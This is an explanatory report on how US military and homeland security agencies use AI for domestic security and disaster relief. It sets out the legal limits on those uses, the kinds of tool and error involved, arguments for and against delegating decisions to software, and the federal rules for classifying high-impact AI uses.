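# Military and Homeland Security AI in Domestic Security and Disaster Relief: Ethics and Governance of Delegated Decisions

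## What military and homeland security AI does at home and in disasters

Armed forces and homeland security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for many domestic tasks, such as mapping wildfires and flooded towns, flagging unusual passports, sorting tips for investigators and matching faces against government records. AI is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce labels, predictions or text. Some of the same products are also used in war. The Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform that Palantir built for the US military, helped responders decide where to send water and medical supplies after Hurricane Helene in 2024, according to National Guard Magazine's *AI & Domestic Response* (2025). US officials now often call AI "Super Intelligence", the name that President Trump ordered to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in September 2026, according to the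 White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Most documented cases are American, partly because most US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses. The Department of Defense is exempt, so less is public about military tools than about homeland security tools. What an agency may do with a tool depends first on the agency's legal powers, so this section describes the actors and their powers before the software.

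### The forces and the agencies

The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force belong to the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. The National Guard is only partly within that structure. Its members are mostly part-time soldiers and airmen, organized by state, who serve under a governor at some times and the president at others. They do much of the military's disaster work. According to an April 2024 article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Guard carried out nearly 400 domestic response operations the year before.

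The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a civilian department, but it includes a military service, the Coast Guard, which rescues people and enforces the law at sea. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard now wants Maven too. DHS also includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which controls the borders and ports of entry; Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds, detains and deports people inside the country; and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief.

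DHS listed 238 AI uses in its 2025 inventory. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, with 86 uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*. CBP reported 83 uses across all purposes, and ICE reported 51, nearly double its number from the year before. DHS classed 35 of the law enforcement uses as "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted 209 active projects in the same inventory, so the 238 probably include tools that were not in use at the time.

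Humanitarian organizations, such as the Red Cross societies and the United Nations' World Food Programme, hand out food, cash and shelter in many of the same emergencies. They cannot arrest or command anyone, but a family missing from their lists may go hungry.

### How soldiers come to work for civilians

US military help to civilian agencies at home is called defense support of civil authorities. The Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010), a directive that the department amended in 2018, governs this support. It covers federal troops, the department's civilian staff and contractors, and Guard members whose governors agree, when they respond to requests for help with domestic emergencies, law enforcement and other domestic activities. The president or the secretary of defense can start such support directly. Otherwise, the lead federal agency, such as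 FEMA, requests it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the research arm of Congress. Past missions have provided food, fuel and medical care after hurricanes and California wildfires. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also lists active-duty troops' support for DHS at the southwest border among these missions.

A request must normally be in writing and include a promise to repay the department. Officials then assess it on six points: legality, lethality (whether anyone may use lethal force), risk (the safety of the troops), cost, appropriateness (whether the support is in the department's interest) and readiness for other missions. None of the six covers whether a map or forecast that the troops bring with them is accurate, or what happens to people it gets wrong. A lawyer could raise privacy under legality, but an official could approve a request for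 mapping help without learning that the help includes AI.

Under the directive's immediate response authority, a local commander who has no time to wait for approval may act on a civil authority's request to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. The commander must notify the military's national operations center at once and reconsider the need within 72 hours of the request. The authority excludes any use of military power over civilians that is "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory". So a base commander could probably give a county sheriff a damage map within the hour, but could not use it to order people out of their homes.

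The directive also restricts military drones, a main source of the imagery that image-analysis AI needs. They need the secretary's express approval to join a support mission, except for certain search and rescue flights, and armed drones may not take part at all. Federal troops stay under federal military command throughout, so a FEMA official who doubts a military analyst's map can object to it or ignore it, but cannot order the analyst to change it.

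### State command, federal command and the limit on policing

A National Guard member can serve in one of three legal statuses. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, distinguishes them by who sets the mission, who pays and who commands. The state does all three on state active duty, and the federal government does all three under Title 10 of the US Code. Under Title 32, the federal government sets the mission and pays, but the governor keeps command. State control is the default, since Guard members are in active federal service only "when ordered thereto under law" (Title 10, U.S. Code, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026) adds that the Guard typically does its domestic security and disaster work on full-time duty with federal pay and a governor in command.

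These labels matter because of the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The Act, codified as *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2023), makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully use any part of those services "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force only in 2021. The Act does not cover the Coast Guard. A briefing from the Oregon Legislature points out that it also does not cover the Guard under Title 32 or on state active duty. A change in duty status can therefore bring a Guard sergeant under the Act even if the sergeant is still operating the same camera. The briefing also describes a separate statute, section 275 of Title 10, which requires rules against soldiers taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests.

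The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* describes statutory exceptions that let a president use troops to suppress genuine rebellions and to enforce federal civil rights laws. The best known is the Insurrection Act.

Recent court cases have tested how far a president can go without it. In October 2025 President Trump called about 300 Illinois Guard members into federal service, and then Guard members from Texas, to protect federal staff and buildings around Chicago. He relied on section 12406 of Title 10, which allows this when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to lift a lower court's block on the deployment. The majority held that "regular forces" probably means the military, not civilian officers. On that reading, the clause probably applies only where soldiers could lawfully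 enforce the law, circumstances the Court called "exceptional". Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that Illinois had waived this argument and that the majority was adding words to the statute. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held that the president's June 2025 takeover of the Guard in Los Angeles was likely illegal as well. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, stresses the court's view that judges may review such orders and owe the president only limited deference.

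The Illinois ruling was preliminary and may not keep soldiers off the streets. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that it leaves the Insurrection Act untouched and could lead presidents to send regular troops instead of the Guard. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) raises the same worry.

These rules all apply to what a soldier does. A soldier needs a legal exception to make an arrest, but the law is much less clear about a soldier who runs software that identifies where a civilian agent should make one, since section 275 is aimed at direct participation and an AI output is only information. The directive does require the secretary of defense to approve most military help to police. But the old distinction between soldiering and policing is hard to apply when the soldier only supplies a location on a screen.

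### Five kinds of tool

Sorting the tools by what their output does for the recipient is useful because products with very different names often do the same job.

Many of the disaster tools display information. Project Theia, a National Guard system, gathers video from helicopters, drones and civilian aircraft, converts it to one format and overlays roads, landmarks and other data. It aims to give everyone in the response the same continually updated map, known as a common operating picture. The California Air National Guard's 163rd Attack Wing has used it, mainly against wildfires.

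Other tools raise alerts. The Coast Guard's planned Coastal Sentinel network would link its existing sensors, put their data on a real-time map and pick out threats. Harper reports that development will start at San Diego in fiscal year 2027. The DHS inventory also lists a "Passport Anomaly Model". An alert can only come from a place with a sensor, so a map that looks complete can still miss threats. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that CBP's plans for large X-ray scanners and similar equipment at the southwest border leave out nine vehicle crossings that handle nearly 40 percent of the passenger traffic there.

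A ranking tool puts cases in order, which matters when there are more cases than staff can handle. Judging by their names, ICE's AI-enhanced tip processing and a DHS tool for smartphone "triage" are ranking tools, and so is any program that orders households by their need for aid. If a team can visit only fifty addresses, ranking an address fifty-first has the same effect as refusing it, though it can look harmless because nobody issues a refusal.

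Identification tools attach a name to a face, fingerprint or voice. MeriTalk counted 38 biometric uses at DHS, 30 of them with facial recognition. One is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with agency records. CBP and ICE agents have used it since May 2025, according to FedScoop, a federal technology news site.

Finally, some tools generate text. DHS launched an internal chatbot in December 2024, and programs like it can draft a report or condense a hundred pages into one. A summary is not itself a decision, but a busy official may read it instead of the full document.

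A large platform can do several of these jobs at once. When the Army used Maven after Helene, the system showed conditions on the ground and helped work out how many truckloads of water an area needed.

### From an aerial photograph to a rescue crew

When the Civil Air Patrol, the Air Force's volunteer auxiliary, photographs a flooded street, analysts have to turn the images into something first responders can use. Colonel Brian McGarry of the National Guard Bureau described the process in National Guard Magazine. Analysts pick out images of the worst-hit areas, match them to the surrounding infrastructure, label the relevant features, highlight serious damage and send the result to first responders. Project Bellwether, from Alphabet's research lab X, would take over much of the early work. It identifies where a photograph was taken, even if a tornado or flood has changed the landscape, and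 marks the critical infrastructure in it. As of March 2025, the Guard had not yet put it to use.

People can change the result at several points along this path. Whoever plans the flight decides which streets are photographed. The software then places and labels the picture without human intervention, so if it confuses two bridges, the mislabeled picture goes to the analyst. The analyst has the best chance to catch the mistake because they can still look at the photograph itself. This is the natural place for human review, in which a person checks an AI output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. An official in the operations center then chooses where to send a crew. That official may see only a mark on a map, but can check it against radio reports or phone the county.

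The crew is the last check on the map. Rescuers who reach an undamaged street will know at once that the map was wrong, but they won't learn about ruined streets that it left out.

In the older practice that DVIDS describes, a wildfire report climbed from level to level, with "revisions and interpretations" at each, and was out of date when it reached the people in charge. Theia is meant to cut that delay, and the gain could be large because an outdated map is inaccurate. But the people who slowed the report at each level might also have spotted errors in it. The evidence for Theia's success comes mainly from the Guard's own officers, who point to a May 2024 exercise in which it delivered live video from several aircraft to analysts on the ground. The exercise is good evidence that Theia can deliver video, but it doesn't show much about how often the overlay puts a road in the wrong place.

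With Mobile Fortify, the same agent takes the picture on a phone, reads the match and decides what to do about the person standing there.

### Support, delegation and two kinds of error

Decision support is an AI output, such as a map, score, alert or summary, that a person is supposed to weigh before deciding. In a delegated decision, the AI output determines the outcome in practice, regardless of who formally signs it. The difference depends on how people use the tool, so the same software can support decisions in one office and make them in another. An analyst who compares Bellwether's label with the photograph is using decision support. If a large flood creates a long queue and the analyst clicks "approve" on every image without checking, the software is making the decision, although no form records the change. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking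 it enough, makes this more likely.

Any of these tools can make two kinds of error. A false positive flags something that is not there, and a false negative misses something that is there. The terms come from testing and apply only loosely to lists and summaries, but those can contain both kinds of error too.

| What the tool does | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Show | An intact house appears as destroyed | A destroyed house appears as intact |
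| Alert | Officers search a harmless boat | A smuggler's boat goes by |
| Rank | A household with little need lands near the top | A household in urgent need lands near the bottom |
| Identify | The app matches a face to the wrong person | The app fails to find someone who is in the records |
| Write | The summary includes something the documents do not | The summary omits something important |

A single accuracy figure can hide both kinds of error. If a storm destroys 500 of a town's 10,000 houses, a tool that finds 90 percent of the destroyed houses and wrongly flags 5 percent of the intact ones will correctly flag 450 houses, miss 50, and wrongly flag 475. More than half of its 925 flags will be wrong. At the same error rates, that share would be larger if the tool were looking for something rarer, such as smugglers among travelers at a border.

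Operators can often set the confidence level at which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. That may be a good trade after a flood, since a wasted trip takes a crew an hour and a missed family may drown. An agent checking a face match on a phone has reason to want a higher threshold, because a false match may put someone in detention.

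## Deciding which decisions may be handed to a machine

An agency must decide that software should influence a decision at all before it makes sense to choose a threshold for a damage map or a face match. An official can err by keeping a slow, error-prone human process that leads to deaths, or by giving software a judgment that someone was owed from a person. Philosophers and lawyers have debated both mistakes, mostly in the context of weapons, courts and welfare offices. Their arguments also apply to disaster relief, though some are weaker there.

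### The case for delegation

Speed is the most obvious reason to delegate. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, argue that survival depends on early detection and rapid response, and that very large disasters require computers to analyze large amounts of data. This argument holds where harm grows by the hour, as it does for a person trapped under a collapsed roof, and staff cannot keep up with the work. It does not extend to refusing a claim, because an agency loses very little by taking an extra day. Pouresmaeil and colleagues also warn that a badly calibrated system could misdirect resources and make a disaster worse. Their cases are hypothetical, since they knew of no widely publicized disaster that AI had caused.

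People also make mistakes, especially when tired or rushed. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties in war. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in some of them, but the vast majority came from human error, when people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. In 2015 US forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan although the organization had reported its location and the hospital was on a no-strike list. These incidents are good evidence that organizations with careful procedures still make fatal mistakes, but not that software would have made fewer. Devitt and colleagues want AI to catch human mistakes while people direct and override it, so their proposal supports using AI to assist decision-makers,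 not to replace them.

Software can also apply one rule to every case, whereas two caseworkers may treat identical applications differently. Huq (2020) adds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that when either a person or a machine could do a task, the machine will often make fewer errors of both kinds. Refusing such a tool can lead to worse results. In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to drop a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and return to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate.

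But evenness also means that a mistake in a shared model recurs in every similar case, whereas caseworkers' mistakes are scattered. A model that mistakes blue tarpaulins for intact roofs will do so across the whole county. Huq also limits the claim to decisions that come in large numbers and have enough history to support predictions. Many disasters lack that history, because a town's last comparable flood may have been decades ago.

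### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument against delegation is about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had real alternatives. A machine's manual normally settles who had control because it describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

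Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Their behavior depends on data and experience as well as code, and nobody can inspect a neural network and tell what it has learned or failed to learn. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do in a given case. If neither had enough control to be blamed fairly, no one is left to answer for the harm.

Matthias gives an example close to relief work: a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, so some healthy patients will suffer fear and expense even though the programmers did the best they could. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that the machine would then be unnecessary.

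The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. An agency that freezes and tests a damage model before the storm can know roughly how many errors to expect, though it cannot foresee each one. Matthias rejects this reply, arguing that a statistic cannot guarantee against a particular error. That seems too strict. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a known rare side effect is answerable for prescribing it, even though nobody can predict which patient it will harm.

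Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers could not foresee what the system would learn, and may have warned its buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer launched it but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because killing people without such accountability treats them "like vermin", and concludes that using these weapons is wrong. The paper compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to take the blame themselves.

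A program that routes water trucks is very different from the autonomous weapons Sparrow discusses, and he accepts that simpler weapons raise no new problem. But one passage applies more widely. It describes a fighter pilot who acts on icons that an AI system has marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marks are wrong. An official who uses a damage map to decide where to send crews is in a similar position, and so is an agent who reads a name off a phone. Having a person sign off on a decision does not settle who is responsible if that person had no way of knowing the system was wrong.

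### Who remains answerable

Armies maintain that someone is answerable. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that the commander must decide because a commander can be held accountable and a computer cannot. Sparrow had already considered this answer and thought it unfair to punish officers for things they could not control. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens try to remove the unfairness by having a person of sufficiently high standing agree to accept responsibility in advance, like someone signing a blank check. That is fairer to the officer, but it may do little for the victim, who had an interest in someone considering the case beforehand as well as in someone taking the blame afterward.

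Simpson and Müller (2016) give a more convincing reply in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. They agree that parents may be blameless when a child commits a crime that nobody could have foreseen. But a warlord who arms children and leads them into battle is plainly responsible for the killings that follow, because it is at least negligent to give a task to someone not competent to do it. An official who lets an untested model decide whom to rescue is responsible for the same reason, and cannot plead that the model was unpredictable, since that was a reason not to rely on it.

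A system can fail even when everyone has been careful. For such cases, Simpson and Müller use the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be given its cost, its value and who suffers if it fails. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge with a posted limit of five tons, the driver is to blame, and if the bridge breaks because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if a sound bridge collapses in a flood of a size expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. People already accept this gap in blame for bridges and medicines, and the owner of the system may still owe compensation.

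On this view, the moral question is mainly about risk. Using robots is acceptable only if a force that includes them exposes civilians on the other side to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and only if that risk is as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers face a new danger, that the dam will break, but they are less likely to drown.

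This is a better standard than perfection, but it is still demanding. An agency that has never measured its own staff's error rate cannot know whether a machine would lower the risk. It may also be unable to measure the machine's errors if the supplier won't allow testing. Matthias has since come to see the gap partly as a problem of power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

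### A right to a human decision

Even a reliable machine might wrong a person who was owed a human decision. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely on automated processing", though it exempts criminal and security investigations. Huq points out that people shape every algorithm when they design and train it. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has classified someone.

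Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. Machines are often more accurate. People may value taking part in a decision for its own sake, but a human process can baffle them as much as an algorithm. Concern for dignity can support either a human or a machine decision. An official with many cases may rank applicants hastily, expose their failings or dislike them, and some people would rather be judged by a machine than by a powerful stranger.

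The hardest case for this view is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq, who takes the case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, accepts that this was wrong but doubts that human review for everyone is the solution. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades their children deserved and that flawed reviewers raise them, so the appeals add errors. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes a broader right to better decisions from humans or machines.

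This rules out a general right but leaves room for a narrower one. Calibration describes a whole set of decisions, so a well-calibrated system can still contain a false record about Catherine Taylor. Where applicants are likely to know facts missing from the data, giving them a chance to tell someone who can act on those facts is probably worth the effort.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise the different objection that automated decisions rely on what can be counted, which can change the decision itself. An official who meant to find out whether a family can cope may end up measuring how much of its roof is missing. They add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and that people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output. The objection is strong for an aid claim that depends on hardship but weak for the choice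 of a truck route, which depends mostly on distances and quantities.

### What people lose when they stop deciding

Ringquist and Thompson worry about how delegating decisions affects the commander's character as well as the outcome. They borrow Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by making decisions, much as they become brave by doing brave things. Staff officers who habitually defer to a machine lose the ability to notice what the machine left out. Ringquist and Thompson call this moral deskilling and think it can happen even when the machine's answers are better than the officers' own.

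Ringquist and Thompson offer philosophical arguments for this but no measurements, so it is hard to know how fast the loss would happen or how large it would be. But the mechanism is plausible. An emergency manager who has followed a ranking for five hurricane seasons may not notice that a school near the bottom of the list is full of evacuees, and may not know what to do when the network fails. The worry applies most to judgments that people make often and that need moral attention. It is a poor reason to reject a tool in a single emergency, and Ringquist and Thompson acknowledge that ignoring useful tools can be imprudent. They recommend training staff both with and without AI.

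### An experiment on simulated disaster decisions

Experiments can partly answer whether machines decide better than people in a disaster. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) uses five-step scenarios. In the first three steps, the decision-maker judges whether a social media post and its picture are informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian need a post concerns, and how severe the damage in a post is. The last two steps concern damage in a satellite image and in a drone image. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses five, and asking for another item loses one.

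They compared two programs and 61 people with some experience of disasters: 30 volunteers, 19 victims, and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief operations. For the programs, other AI models first turned each post or image into confidence scores for the possible answers. The benchmark program picked the answer with the highest score. The other program had learned by trial and error how to act on the scores. The people saw the posts and images in a web application, without the scores, and clicked on an answer.

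The learned program was right 88 percent of the time, the benchmark 82 percent and the people 63 percent. Dcruz and colleagues put the program's lead over people at 38.93 percent, which is a relative gain; the difference is about 25 percentage points. They also report "60.94% greater stability", which compares the program with the benchmark, not with people. The standard deviation of the accuracy score was 0.15 for the program and 0.3841 for the benchmark. Some other figures are hard to reconcile. The program reportedly earned all five points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would put its average above four, but its reported average is 1.4.

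The comparison with humans has bigger problems. Answers counted as correct if they matched stored labels, which the researchers had simplified inconsistently. A building with minor damage counted as "major damage" in the satellite images and as "no damage" in the drone images. A program can learn such a convention from thousands of examples, but the participants had only a tutorial. The experiment also provides little evidence that tired people make more mistakes. Dcruz and colleagues suggest that fatigue made people less accurate, on the grounds that those who completed the most scenarios did worse. The stakeholder who completed the most scored 59 percent, against 65 percent for all stakeholders, but the volunteer who completed the most scored above the volunteers' average.

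The test also differed greatly from a real operation. The software picked each item at random, so the five steps did not follow a single disaster, and nobody sent out a crew or called a county. A wrong answer lost five points whether it reported a destroyed building that wasn't there or missed a real one. The model that scored the drone images found only 47 percent of the destroyed buildings. The researchers did not test a person who sees both the image and the scores, which is how many agencies would use such a tool. The results are fair evidence that software can sort disaster images quickly and consistently, but they have no bearing on whether it should refuse someone aid. Dcruz and colleagues call for ethical and legal checks, and for safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions, before anyone uses the system in practice.

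### Six questions to ask before delegating

An official can turn these arguments into six questions about a proposed use.

1. Can the decision be reversed? The official should ask whether the person can be put back where they were, not just whether someone can correct the file.
2. Does it help or coerce? Sparrow's demand that someone answer for the decision is strongest when the state uses force, and weaker when it hands out water.
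3. How much does delay cost, and whom does it hurt? Speed is only a reason to delegate if waiting does real harm.
4. Who bears the errors? Following Simpson and Müller, the people exposed to the machine's mistakes should themselves be safer than they would be without it.
5. Can the person contest it? They need to know about the decision and reach someone who can change it before the harm is done.
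6. Is a competent human available in time? The cancer program is easiest to defend where there is no pathologist.

Coercion that nobody can undo should normally rule out delegation, whatever the other answers are, so the answers cannot simply be added into a score. Serious harm from delay and a shortage of competent people can justify delegating even a grave decision, if there is good evidence that the machine lowers the risk for those exposed to it.

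| | Routing water trucks | Ranking collapsed buildings for search | Refusing disaster aid | Detaining a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Mostly, within hours | Not for someone who dies waiting | The refusal is, the weeks without help are not | No, lost liberty cannot be given back |
| Help or coercion? | Help | Help | Withholding help | Coercion |
| Cost of delay | High | Very high | Low for a refusal, high for an approval | Usually low, unless the person may flee |
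| Who bears the errors? | Places with little data | People trapped low on the list | Applicants with wrong or unusual records | The person wrongly identified |
| Contestable? | Yes, by phone or through drivers | Barely, though neighbors can speak up | Yes, given notice and reasons | Rarely on the spot |
| Competent human in time? | Usually | Too few | Yes, within days | Yes, the agent is there |

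Routing water trucks is a good task to delegate to a machine. The main danger is that a district without power or phone service sends no requests and so appears to need nothing. Drivers and county officials should therefore be able to redirect a truck without waiting for permission, and dispatchers should sometimes plan routes by hand so that they can still do it when the network fails.

Ranking collapsed buildings is harder, because a mistake can kill. Suppose engineers can inspect only 40 of 400 buildings before nightfall. People would also die if crews waited for the engineers to finish, so an agency may start from a machine's ranking if tests show that it leads crews to more survivors than their usual methods would. A model that misses half of the destroyed buildings might still pass that test if crews do even worse without it. The agency should keep some teams free to follow shouts,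 search dogs and neighbors' reports, which would give people in low-ranked buildings another chance.

Software may approve clear applications for aid, since a mistaken approval costs money while a quick one helps a family at once. A person should make any refusal, because the applicant may know something that is not in the records and there is usually time to listen. This is why the rule allows a system to queue an application but not reject it. The rule protects people only if the queue keeps moving, since an application too far down the queue is in effect refused.

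An agency should not delegate the decision to detain someone to a machine. A face match can be a reason to ask more questions, but the agent is already there and can examine documents, call a colleague and hear the person's explanation. The risk is that the agent, like Sparrow's pilot, makes the final decision based only on a label. If the agent stops inquiring once there is a match, the agency has in effect delegated the decision.

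### Where reasonable people still differ

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about how to distribute risk. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another nearly removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, and about 11 die. Someone who counts only lives will choose the second policy. Simpson and Müller object that it makes some people less safe for the sake of others. A ranking of search areas could present the same choice if following it saved more people overall but drew crews away from a district of makeshift housing where the model performs poorly.

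They would accept a policy that makes everyone safer but helps some people more than others, if a more equal one isn't available. A strict egalitarian might reject it and ask why the same district should always gain least.

People disagree about detention for a different reason. Suppose careful tests showed that a face-matching system led to fewer wrongful detentions than agents' own judgment. Huq's reasoning would then support using the system, since a right to human judgment would put more innocent people in custody. Others would still object that no one should lose their liberty unless another person has considered their case. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) revisits the case against autonomous weapons with respect as a central theme, and an error rate cannot measure respect. But an innocent person held overnight because of an agent's hunch may not feel much more respected because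 a human made the mistake.

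## Classifying a tool and disclosing its use

Once an agency has decided that software may influence a decision, it has to classify the tool. The class determines which tests and safeguards the tool needs and how much the public will learn about it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as memo M-25-21, sets out the rules that US federal agencies follow. Russell Vought issued it in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. It replaced a Biden administration memo and kept most of its protections, but merged the older memo's separate labels for effects on rights and on safety into a single label, "high-impact".

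Agencies classify their own tools, so a great deal depends on how they read a few words of the memo.

### What makes a use high-impact

The memo classifies each use of AI rather than the product as a whole. Its rules apply only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, so a platform that draws maps and also ranks households could contain uses in different classes. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, but a learning system is not excluded for being simple.

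A use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, jobs and critical government services. A damage map can therefore be high-impact even if it affects nobody's legal rights, because choosing where to send a rescue crew affects people's safety.

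Most disputes are about the words "a principal basis". A decision can have more than one principal basis, so the AI output need not be the only reason for it. Vought adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Under a footnote, though, AI can play a part in a sensitive process without being high-impact if its output does not serve as a principal basis for the agency's action. The presence of a human reviewer therefore does not determine whether a use is high-impact, and the agency has to find out how much the output contributes in practice. The threshold is lower than the one for a delegated decision, because an official may weigh a score seriously against other evidence and still treat it as one of the main reasons for acting.

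The memo also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers safety-critical functions of emergency services, which probably includes software that sets the order of rescues. Another covers many police uses, including matching faces, identifying suspects, tracking vehicles, monitoring social media and detecting weapons. Others cover risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country, decisions on critical federal benefits, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

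An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that finding at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

### The safeguards, and who can avoid them

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Before deployment, the agency must test the tool in a way that reflects what it expects to happen in the real world. If the supplier withholds the model, the agency must still test it, for example by submitting cases and studying the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the tool comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

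The other practices mostly apply once the tool is in use. The agency must monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. It must give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It must also let users and the public give feedback where appropriate.

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to assess whether a tool performed worse for some demographic groups, and the current memo does not repeat this requirement. Agencies must still describe any data about legally protected groups and plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination. But an agency could report one overall accuracy figure for a face-matching tool without checking whether most of the errors fall on one group.

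A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible.

| Status of the use | What the agency must do | What it must publish |
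|---|---|---|
| Not high-impact | Follow ordinary law and policy | An inventory entry |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | Give the chief AI officer written reasons | An inventory entry and a summary of the reasons |
| High-impact | Carry out all seven practices or stop | An inventory entry |
| High-impact with a waiver | Carry out the remaining practices, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days | An inventory entry and a summary of the waiver and its reasons |
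| Pilot of a high-impact use | Obtain certification and apply the practices where practicable | An inventory entry |

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

Military tools are harder to classify. The Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory but not from the seven practices, so a military program that sorts flood photographs could need testing and an impact assessment even though it appears on no public list. The memo does not apply to AI used as a component of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for commanding military forces. The Maven Smart System probably belongs in that category, and the memo does not clearly cover it even when soldiers use it to send water to a flooded town.

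### A border tower as a test case

DHS watches stretches of the border with surveillance towers made by the defense company Anduril. The towers' software looks for people, vehicles and animals in camera images, judges whether an object is probably a person, and alerts border agents. DHS does not class this use as high-impact. Froude (2026) reports in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department's reason is that the AI only alerts agents when something it has learned to recognize appears.

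The tower clearly uses AI, and its alerts can have serious consequences. Agents may stop, question and arrest the person they find, or save the life of someone lost in the desert. The definition covers both liberty and safety. It is harder to determine whether the alert is a principal basis for what the agents do.

That depends on the decision. Agents presumably rely mostly on what they see and what the person tells them when they arrest someone, but they may have little except the alert when they decide where to drive. Froude, a research analyst at the legal organization Democracy Forward, argues that the tower's alerts determine where armed officers go because agents cannot scan the whole border themselves. The memo covers "decisions or actions", so sending officers counts even if the arrest is a separate decision.

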